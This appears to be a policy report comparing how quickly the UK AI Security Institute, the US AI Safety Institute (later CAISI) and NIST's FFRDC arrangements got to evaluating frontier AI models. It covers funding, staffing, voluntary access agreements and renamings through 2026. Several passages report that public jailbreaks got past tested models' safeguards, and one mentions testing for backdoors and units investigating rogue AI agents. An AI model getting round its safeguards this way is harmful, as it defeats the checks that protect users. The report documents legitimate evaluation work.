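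The institute published its first results in May 2024, after testing several publicly available language models in April. It found that the models could provide knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses, that they struggled in some areas, and that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them. Also in May, it released Inspect, its software for running such tests, free for anyone to use.

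Those published tests used models that were already public, so a lack of special access can't explain why the tests came more than six months after the launch. The institute probably needed the time to hire people and build good tests. An FFRDC's operator would need time for the same work after winning its contract, unless it already had an AI testing team.

### Access that depends on consent

The institute has no power of its own to make a company hand over a model. The department acknowledged in its November 2023 paper that the institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. The companies had originally promised this access to the taskforce, so the department still had to ask them to extend the promise to the institute.

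The institute responded to doubts about this arrangement by saying it worked in practice. In May 2024 it reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. This is fairly thin evidence, because the institute didn't name the companies, say how many unreleased models it had tested or describe how much time and access it had. A company could engage with the institute and still give its testers too little time to find anything serious.

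The department conceded that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do or show that its safeguards worked. The institute, which was not a regulator, would therefore not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

The institute's modest role, testing models only when companies agreed, probably helped the government move quickly. A body that could block a product would almost certainly have needed an Act of Parliament, and companies would have had strong reasons to fight over its powers. Companies could also refuse to be tested by an FFRDC, because a government contract gives its operator no power over them, so neither form has an advantage in getting access.

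The argument continued in a May 2026 exchange that Westminster Brief published. A member of Parliament said it was insufficient to rely on voluntary commitments through the institute. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Such rules can limit what a company does with a finished product, but they don't guarantee that the institute can examine a model before release.

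### A new name in 2025

The Labour Party replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024 and kept the institute. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The new name reflected a focus on risks to national security and on crime, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS Group, a defense and aerospace trade body. Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the institute would also get a team to study criminal misuse of AI.

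This was the second time in less than two years that ministers had changed the organization's emphasis without passing a law. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but it also means that researchers who join to work on one problem can find the government has become more interested in another.

### Staff, money and testing in 2026

The institute still has no founding statute. Its website has described it as a directorate (an ordinary administrative division) of the science department, and it has belonged to the Cabinet Office since July 2026. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. In her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd emphasized its commitment to scientific research.

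Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November. Some people hired in the rush before the summit have stayed. Jade Leung, for example, left OpenAI to join the taskforce in October 2023, became chief technology officer the following spring, and is now vice-chair.

The institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. The annual figure is probably about right, since the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies around $80 million.

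The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirmed that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, about 60 percent of the institute's current budget. The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, so the government is still creating specialized units by announcing and funding them.

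The institute now does much more than the first tests of 2024. It examines the most powerful models before release and compares models after release. In one recent study, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government could use such a result to estimate how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

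The institute also still communicates directly with the prime minister. In its November letter, it warned Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on November 30.

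Prime Minister Burnham then offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted their models independently evaluated. Three years after the institute's launch, he was still asking the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

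## The United States AI Safety Institute

The US institute published its first test of an AI model 384 days after the Commerce Department announced the institute. NIST took 131 days longer than that just to choose an operator for its cybersecurity FFRDC. Even so, the institute spent much of its first year waiting. Congress first funded it 129 days after the announcement, and the Commerce Secretary named its first technical leader from outside government after 167 days.

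| Milestone | Date | Days from announcement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute announced | November 1, 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Director named | February 7, 2024 | 98 | 3.2 |
| Consortium launched | February 2024 | About 100 | 3.3 |
| First appropriation signed | March 9, 2024 | 129 | 4.2 |
| First outside technical leader named | April 16, 2024 | 167 | 5.5 |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 29, 2024 | 302 | 9.9 |
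| First test of an unreleased model finished | By October 22, 2024 | 356 at most | 11.7 |
| First published test results | November 19, 2024 | 384 | 12.6 |
| Survival of a change of government | January 20, 2025 | 446 | 14.7 |

The UK institute took about 390 days to publish its first results, almost the same time as the American institute. But the UK count starts on the day the British government committed £100 million, while the American count starts with a press release.

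### A unit under powers NIST already had

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute while Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute would support the duties that the order gave to Commerce, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its main job would be to evaluate the most advanced models. It would also develop standards for testing AI and for authenticating AI-generated content.

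Congress didn't have to pass a law first, because existing statutes allowed NIST to study AI and write standards for it. The next day, NIST relied on those statutes and the federal law on research agreements to invite organizations to join a consortium. Trump's later repeal of Biden's order removed the institute's original assignment but didn't change NIST's powers.

The department could also fill the institute's two top posts with people already in government, without recruiting from AI companies. Elham Tabassi, who became chief technology officer, was already NIST's chief AI adviser. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, came from the White House, where she advised the president on economic policy.

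The process was informal enough that the institute's creation date is unclear, whereas an FFRDC's contract is dated. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, NIST's February 2024 announcement of Kelly's appointment, states that the institute "will be established" at NIST and, two sentences later, that it "was established" there.

### Ten million dollars, four months late

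The announcement came a month into the federal fiscal year, before Congress had passed a full budget for that year. The government was running on stopgap funding, which generally doesn't let agencies start new programs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators were still asking the Appropriations Committee in January 2024 to approve $10 million to set up the institute.

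A package of six spending bills gave NIST "up to" $10 million for the institute. Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds applaud $10M in approved funding* dates the Senate's vote to March 7, and Biden signed the package that Saturday. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called the money a down payment.

According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*, the $10 million for the institute also had to cover other NIST responsibilities. The same bill cut NIST's total funding by $190 million, from $1.65 billion to $1.46 billion, so NIST had to build the institute while finding savings almost everywhere else.

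In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million as a one-time grant from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government-wide fund that mainly pays for better computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the money as support for the institute's growth. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for an additional $10 million in regular funding, but Congress didn't provide it, Stevens told FedScoop in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

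The US institute had a director 31 days before it had an appropriation, whereas the UK government committed money 55 days before it named a chair. During those 31 days, Kelly could plan but could hardly promise anyone a job.

An FFRDC at NIST would have faced the same wait, because its money would come from the same annual spending bill.

### Recruiting on federal terms

Raimondo announced five more leaders on April 16, 2024. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit that started ARC Evals, the testing group that worked with the UK taskforce. The other four were a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute had seven named leaders five and a half months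 after it was announced, and only Tabassi and Christiano had clearly technical jobs.

Pay was an obstacle to hiring. The top salary on the main civil-service pay scale was $191,900 in 2024, far below what a leading AI company would offer an experienced researcher. Ordinary federal hiring is also slow, because an agency must advertise the job, rank the applicants and give preference to veterans.

Several special authorities can ease these limits:

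- Direct hire lets an agency make an offer to a qualified person without ranking everyone who applied. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, authorized it for certain AI jobs in December 2023. It makes hiring faster but doesn't raise the salary.
- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, eligible nonprofits and FFRDCs lend employees to a federal agency, usually for up to two years at first. The person can stay on the home organization's payroll. AI companies can't lend staff this way.
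- A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a federal laboratory accept staff and money from an outside partner. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory can use the partner's money to hire people who don't count toward the agency's limit on staff numbers.

The last of these would be awkward for an institute that tests AI. If a developer paid for the testers or lent them, the institute would have the same conflict of interest that the FFRDC rules are meant to prevent.

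The institute could also borrow experts from other agencies, as it did for its second published test. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Being inside the government was an advantage here because people with security clearances and knowledge of biological weapons are hard to hire at any salary, and the institute needed them only briefly.

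If one employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the institute's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The UK institute already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC spends more than twice the American institute's budget, in a field where salaries are much lower.

### Two hundred partners without a procurement

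The consortium was the fastest part of the project. NIST's notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, published on November 2, 2023, invited any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Each applicant sent a letter describing its role, expertise and the resources it would bring. NIST would select participants with complete letters on a first come, first served basis, and each would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Work could begin as early as December 4.

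NIST didn't need a procurement competition because it wasn't buying anything. In a CRADA, both sides can contribute staff, equipment, buildings and services to a joint project. The partner can also contribute money, but the government can't give money to a partner outside the federal government. By law, a CRADA is not a procurement contract, so the FAR's bidding rules don't apply and there is no award for a losing bidder to challenge at GAO.

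These agreements suit companies with secrets to protect. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from a partner, and it can protect some results of the joint work for up to five years. If a government laboratory can offer this protection itself, NIST's 2014 argument that it needed an FFRDC to handle companies' intellectual property is weaker.

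NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). In February, NIST (2024) announced a consortium of more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Going from an open invitation to 200 members took about 100 days. The FFRDC procurement, which selected one operator, took five times as long.

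The comparison makes the consortium look better than it should, though. NIST can order an FFRDC's operator to do a task by a certain date and pay it for the work. It couldn't pay consortium members, so their only reason to contribute was their own interest. Some members were companies whose models the institute would want to test. Such a group can help write guidelines on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or on watermarking AI-generated content, but it can't replace a laboratory that examines an unreleased model and gives the government an independent assessment.

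By October 2024, the consortium had about 280 members. In its review of the year, the Department of Commerce also said it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute. "Staffed" somewhat overstated what the institute had on $10 million a year, but it had completed its first test by then.

### The first tests

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the UK institute. The agreements built on voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House, so the American institute depended on the companies' consent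 as much as the British one did.

The agreements led to a test within 54 days. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, and confirmed in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that the two institutes had already tested it. NIST published the results four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

The American testers gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 32.5 percent. The best older model used for comparison solved 35 percent. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, it did about as well as the older models and usually much worse than human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software (tools for analyzing biological data such as DNA sequences), it sometimes beat the experts. Publicly known jailbreaks usually got past its safeguards.

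In December the institutes published the results of a second joint test in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The test used the same number of public cyber challenges as the first. The model solved 45 percent of them, including three on cryptography that no comparison model had solved. Otherwise it performed largely on par with the comparison models.

Both institutes warned that small differences in scores might be within the margin of error, and one result suggests that the margin could be fairly large. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent in November on a test of how well a model could improve other machine-learning models. In December, Sonnet was one of the models compared with o1, but the best score among those models on what appears to be the same test was 49 percent. Either the testers didn't run Sonnet on that test again, or it scored at least eight points lower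 a month later.

The American team still relied on public collections of problems to test cyber skills, jailbreaks and machine-learning work. The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 cyber challenges and some of its jailbreaks itself. Public problems are quicker to set up, but a model may have seen them, or their answers, during training.

The institute finished the Sonnet test at most 227 days after its first appropriation. The UK team took up to 287 days from its funding to testing unreleased models. The US institute was probably faster because its British partner already had experience and testing software. Without the British work, it would likely have been slower than the UK team, and by a wider margin.

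### A new name for much the same work

When the administration changed in January 2025, no law had established the institute, and the new president opposed the executive order behind it. Kelly left in February. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security for too long, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

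The center's duties changed less than the language used to describe them. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same", and the department's list of tasks supports that. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

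Some of the center's tasks were new. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, it would look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The second task is a strange one for a testing laboratory, because arguing against regulation abroad may make it harder to persuade foreign governments that its test results are neutral.

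The White House gave the center more work in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, calling on it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team was still testing models and publishing its findings eight months into the administration that had dropped "safety" from the center's name.

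NIST also kept the consortium, using one Federal Register notice in May 2026 to rename it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revise its research and invite new members (NIST, 2026). The agency could ask existing members to sign amended agreements, and it planned to review new applicants about twice a year.

### Three leaders in four months

The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and still held both jobs in November.

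Other agencies meanwhile took on part of the testing. In June, Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The order gave the director of the NSA authority over the standards and the final decision about which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes FFRDCs as outside assessors. The government can ask developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before trusted partners get them. The center's remit had covered only unclassified tests, so it didn't formally lose a task, but the most sensitive cyber work was now done outside it.

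The center also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer may ask for this because it wants a stronger tester, or because it prefers a small voluntary center to a regulator.

In late September Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The center soon had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

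The center's chain of command was also changing. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which suggests the arrangement was still unsettled.

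Critics of the move fear that political appointees could soften or bury unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think it could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports this view, because direct access to the prime minister was one of the UK institute's main advantages, but that institute also kept publishing. If a center reports to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

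### How much survived

This record gives good grounds for calling the institute fragile. It has had three names in three years and lost a director within days of hiring him. Its allocation in November 2026 was $10 million a year, the same as the maximum in its first appropriation, although the models it tests have become far more capable and the department has given it more to do. No law required it to keep its directors, reports or agreements, so officials could easily remove or end any of them.

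Good evidence also supports the opposite reading. A new president repealed the order that led to the institute, and his commerce secretary publicly attacked the thinking behind it. Officials could have closed it in 2025 with a press release, but they chose to keep the unit, its place in NIST and its main task. It continued testing and publishing into 2026. In CNA's October report, the institute still had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

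On balance, the institute's testing work lasted better than its independence. Both administrations wanted someone in government who could test advanced models, so the work had support whatever the institute was called. Neither had committed its successors to publishing the results. The government can still test AI, but by the summer of 2026 the public could no longer learn from the institute what the tests found.

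An FFRDC would have been protected from some of this. Its director and researchers work for the operator, so a commerce secretary can't fire them directly. NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC has kept the same operator since 2014. But the sponsor still assigns the tasks and pays for them, so an administration could order an FFRDC to do less testing.

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). H.R. 8516, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would require the director of NIST to establish the center. A secretary could then no longer abolish it by announcement alone. But the requirement is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the center would still have to wait for Congress to fund it each year, as it did in its first winter.

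## Giving AI work to an FFRDC operator already under contract

NIST started two AI centers in the fall of 2025 without creating an FFRDC or holding a competition. It ordered the work from MITRE under the contract for its cybersecurity FFRDC, and the orders took effect 83 and 53 days before NIST announced the centers. This is the fastest way to use the FFRDC model, but the work has to fit the existing center's mission. Tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack would fit the cybersecurity FFRDC's mission, but tests for biological or chemical risks probably wouldn't.

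### Two orders under the 2014 contract

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced a $20 million investment in two centers. The AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity is meant to get AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) into American factories. The AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats is meant to develop agents that defend services such as power and water.

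NIST called the arrangement an "award" and a "new agreement" without naming the legal instrument. Contract data show that it consists of two delivery orders, which are instructions to do particular work under an existing contract. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770154* lists the order for the manufacturing center at $9,895,000, and its *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170* lists the one for critical infrastructure at $9,885,000. The total of $19.78 million is almost certainly the $20 million in the announcement.

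Both orders fall under the contract that MITRE won in 2014 to run the cybersecurity FFRDC. Legally, the two new "centers" are therefore projects within that FFRDC rather than separate FFRDCs.

The work also draws on the rest of MITRE. In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said the company was bringing "all of MITRE to bear". MITRE (2025) said the centers would use its AI laboratory, its Federal AI Sandbox and public tools such as ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. A new operator would have to build or buy many of these resources before it could start.

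HigherGov estimates that each order would support about 52 full-time workers, or roughly $190,000 per worker. This is a commercial estimate, not a headcount. Across the two orders, NIST committed about twice what its own AI institute gets in a year.

### From plan to order in a few months

The timeline for creating an FFRDC usually starts with a notice of intent, but these centers didn't need one. NIST linked them to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. If that plan prompted the centers, NIST took at most three months to go from the plan to the manufacturing order, which took effect on September 30. The idea may have predated the plan.

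The contract records are dated September 11 and 19, so NIST probably placed both orders by mid-September, just before the fiscal year ended. NIST said it would use existing resources, so the centers, unlike its AI institute in 2024, didn't have to wait for Congress to fund them separately.

The records list both orders as "full and open competition", which is a little misleading because the competition took place in 2014 and only MITRE has been able to receive orders under the contract since then. NIST could move quickly in 2025 because it had already spent 515 days creating the FFRDC.

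The contract also had plenty of room under its ceiling, and the two AI orders use less than half a percent of it.

Federal law generally lets rival companies protest an order of this size only on the grounds that it exceeds the scope, length or maximum value of the underlying contract. A company could have argued that drone manufacturing was outside the scope of a cybersecurity contract.

### What the centers had done by August 2026

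On August 4, 2026, NIST announced that the centers would take part in the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The program had just expanded to 20 agencies with combined commitments of more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). NIST joined by signing a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science. NIST's announcement mentioned no additional money for the centers.

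NIST reported that the manufacturing center had launched a project on drones for civilian and military use, with the goal of using AI to raise production capacity tenfold in two years. The critical infrastructure center was to speed up development of agents that detect and repair cyberthreats. NIST reported no finished tool, test result or publication from either center.

By then, 308 days had passed since the manufacturing order took effect. The UK institute was testing unreleased models within 287 days of its first funding, so issuing a contract quickly doesn't guarantee early results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MITRE, since a factory system takes longer to build than a set of test questions, and MITRE may have delivered work that NIST hasn't published.

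The orders also covered much less time than the plans. Each ran for one year, with no option to extend in the original record, and the terms ended on September 29 and October 29, 2026. NIST described the projects in August as two-year sprints, and Abe hoped for a major impact within three years. NIST would have to extend the orders or place new ones to finish even the sprints. Short orders are easy to start, but a later administration could also drop them easily.

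Skipping the public notice also meant that outsiders learned of the AI centers in 2025 only after the orders had taken effect, whereas in 2013 dozens of people and organizations could question the planned FFRDC before NIST chose an operator. Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio told CyberScoop that technologists too often build centers like NIST's for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. A comment period would have let those people object while NIST could still change the orders, though it wouldn't have guaranteed them any influence.

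### How far the mission stretches

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-3 Using an FFRDC* requires all work that an agency places with an FFRDC to be within the center's "purpose, mission, general scope of effort, or special competency". The "or" gives sponsors some freedom, because work outside the written mission might still fall within the center's special competency. If the work would change the center's basic purpose, the sponsor must follow the same notice and approval process as for a new center.

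When NIST awarded the contract for its FFRDC in 2014, it described the center as the first "solely dedicated to enhancing the security of the nation's information systems". Protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks fits that purpose easily, but a manufacturing productivity goal, such as a tenfold increase in drone production, is much harder to fit.

NIST titled the manufacturing order "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services". The title includes cybersecurity, the FFRDC's subject, but the goals NIST announced in August were about output. Automated factories also need protection from hackers, and MITRE may be working on that. The order lists the place of work as McLean, Virginia, where MITRE has its headquarters, while the critical infrastructure order lists Rockville, Maryland, the home of NIST's cybersecurity center.

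The manufacturing order suggests that NIST reads the mission broadly. The order is a weak precedent, though, because an agency's reading of its own contract doesn't bind GAO or a court.

### Testing frontier models under a cybersecurity mission

A good part of AI evaluation is cybersecurity work. Testers check whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, whether an attacker can get around its safeguards, and whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it. MITRE describes the FFRDC's work as confronting cybersecurity challenges that threaten national security, public safety and economic prosperity, and these tests fit that description. NIST also said in December 2025 that the two new centers would develop "technology evaluations" to address reliance on insecure AI and adversaries' use of AI.

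A sponsor could go further and argue that testing a model takes much the same skills whatever the subject. Testers need secure access to the model, software to run thousands of trials, and ways to bring out abilities that don't appear at first. If MITRE's staff can do this for cyberattacks, the sponsor could call AI testing a special competency and add biology or persuasion to the subjects they test.

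By that argument, the mission would cover every question someone can put to a computer program, which would leave it without limits because nearly all modern research uses software. Whether a model can help make a pathogen is mainly a question about biology, and the testers need biologists to write the questions and judge the answers. NIST would also have to justify departing from its own narrow reading of the Software Engineering Institute's mission in 2014.

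NIST has bought several kinds of evaluation work elsewhere. In September 2025, the month the manufacturing order took effect, it hired a company called Analygence, for up to $2.1 million, to develop tasks for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, according to HigherGov. The work would have suited the cybersecurity FFRDC well. NIST reserved the competition for small businesses and got two bids.

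A month later, Signature Science (2025) announced that NIST's AI institute had chosen it to develop benchmarks of models' chemical and biological abilities, for up to $3 million. MeriTalk reported that NIST has also looked for companies that could host open models for the institute's evaluations.

NIST may have bought from small firms because they were cheaper or more specialized, so these purchases don't show that it thought the FFRDC couldn't legally do the work. But they would make it harder for NIST to argue that existing sources can't do evaluations and that it therefore needs an FFRDC. They also show another quick route that doesn't use an FFRDC, at least for the parts of the work that a company can do without conflicts of interest.

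NIST could probably order cyber evaluations from its FFRDC immediately, but a general program of frontier-model testing would need a change of purpose. That change would require the 90-day notice and might also require a new competition. An agency normally has to open added work to competition if the original bidders couldn't reasonably have expected it, and the companies that bid in 2014 to help businesses secure their computers could hardly have expected to test AI models for knowledge of pathogens.

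The government could avoid the problem by having NIST's FFRDC test models' cyber abilities and Homeland Security's biodefense center test their biological ones. Each center would stay close to its mission, but developers would have to give two contractors access to their unreleased models, and someone in government would have to combine the results.

### Orders from agencies that don't sponsor the center

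An agency can also use an FFRDC that another agency sponsors, if the sponsor allows it. The agency usually sends the sponsor a request and the money. The sponsor then places the order and is responsible for making sure the work falls within the FFRDC's scope.

Many of these requests rely on the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy through another. The requesting agency must explain in a signed document why this is better than hiring a company itself. It must also determine that using another agency's contract is the best way to buy the work. A rule in the Federal Register (2012) let agencies put both justifications for an FFRDC into one document.

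Alternatively, the sponsor can let the other agency contract with the FFRDC directly. That agency then has to comply with the competition rules itself.

Two agencies used NIST's FFRDC in this way in the weeks before the AI centers began. The table shows all four orders.

| Work | Agency that pays | Start | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public catalog of software vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | September 1, 2025 | $8.2 million |
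| Cybersecurity support for the Space Force's Space Systems Command | Air Force | September 1, 2025 | $1.9 million |
| AI center for manufacturing | NIST | September 30, 2025 | $9.9 million |
| AI center for critical infrastructure | NIST | October 30, 2025 | $9.9 million |

NIST's contracting office placed the orders for the other agencies, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* and *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770131*. The four orders are worth up to $29.9 million, more than the FFRDC had received in an average year. When the record was made, the Air Force had put only about a tenth of its money on the contract, so a maximum value can overstate what an operator has available to spend.

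Unlike the previous two outside orders, one from the National Science Foundation was for AI work. Congress had called for an AI scholarship-for-service program, which pays for students' training in return for government work. MITRE began assessing the program for the foundation on October 1, 2023, under a one-year order worth $1,996,675, according to HigherGov's *TIRNO99D00005-49100423F0222*. The foundation's own contracting office placed the order. Judging by its number, the underlying contract appears to belong to the Internal Revenue Service, which sponsors an FFRDC that MITRE runs.

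Under this small order, MITRE billed about 9,900 hours in 2024, equal to roughly five full-time workers, at an average of $173 an hour. The order ended on September 30, 2024, and another appears to have followed it. MITRE was assessing a scholarship program, which is very different from testing an AI model, so the case is evidence about the contracting route but not about how fast an FFRDC could evaluate AI models.

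If the contract is the one for the tax agency's center, the case also shows how much interpretations of a center's mission can vary. In 2012 the Medicare agency considered that center limited to modernizing information technology. Eleven years later, the National Science Foundation could apparently use it to study scholarships.

An agency that wanted cyber tests of AI models could make the same kind of arrangement with NIST. It would avoid the long wait for a center of its own, but it would need NIST's permission for each new order and have to share MITRE's AI specialists with NIST's own projects.

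## How long a new AI FFRDC would take, and what the wait would cost

An FFRDC for AI evaluation would probably take 17 or 18 months to go from first public notice to a contract with an operator, and more than two years to deliver its first product. The US institute finished its first test in less than a year. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the length of task that the best models can complete would double about four times while the sponsor set up the center.

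### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the first public notice or announcement, whose date is next to each name. The AI work that NIST ordered from MITRE in 2025 had no such notice, so its count starts when the order took effect.

| Case and day 0 | Leader or operator | Money | First staff | First usable output | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute (September 10, 2003) | 226 | About 226 | Unknown | Unknown | Replaced after five years |
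| Homeland Security's systems engineering institute (April 3, 2008) | 336 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same operator since 2009 |
| Homeland Security's studies institute (June 11, 2008) | 267 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Replaced in 2016 |
| Medicare agency's FFRDC (March 17, 2011) | 560 | 560 | Unknown | Unknown | Same operator since 2012 |
| NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC (April 22, 2013) | 515 | About 515 | 525 at the earliest | About 850 | Renewed to 2029 |
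| State Department's three FFRDCs (May 17, 2024) | Probably none by 625 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NIST's AI center for manufacturing, under an existing FFRDC (September 30, 2025) | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None reported by 308 | Original order ran for one year |
| UK institute (April 24, 2023) | 55 | 0 | 136 at most | 287 at most | Kept by a new government, about 440 |
| US institute (November 1, 2023) | 98 | 129 | About 98 | 356 at most | Kept by a new administration, 446 |

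The 850-day figure for an FFRDC's first output comes from a single center, because first products are much harder to date than contracts. That output was a draft security guide for electric utilities, which is quite different from a test of a language model.

NIST and the Medicare agency spent months publishing notices, preparing the request for proposals, and running the competition. An institute inside government skips all three stages but has to wait for money and people. The US institute waited 129 days for its first appropriation and another 38 for its first technical leader from outside government, then took at most 189 more to finish a test.

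Once a body had money, it mattered much less whether it was an FFRDC or an institute inside government. Both institutes were testing unreleased models within 287 days of getting their money, while NIST's FFRDC took about 335 days from the award to its draft guide. Measured from its first notice, the FFRDC was about 490 days slower than the US institute, and nearly four-fifths of that delay came before the FFRDC had any money.

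### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, has proposed an FFRDC for AI at the Commerce Department, called the National AI Laboratory. The lab would develop ways to measure and test AI models, support international standards, look for security risks, and advise on export controls. Some of its research would take years, but it would also evaluate new models regularly and respond quickly to urgent problems.

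The Federation wants Commerce to create the laboratory within two years. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. A smaller prototype, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

According to the Federation, recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to establish after their initial announcement. The five completed cases took between 7 and 18 months to get an operator, with an average of 12.5, so this estimate is close to the slowest. But it fits the Medicare and NIST centers, the last two entirely new ones, which took 18.4 and 16.9 months.

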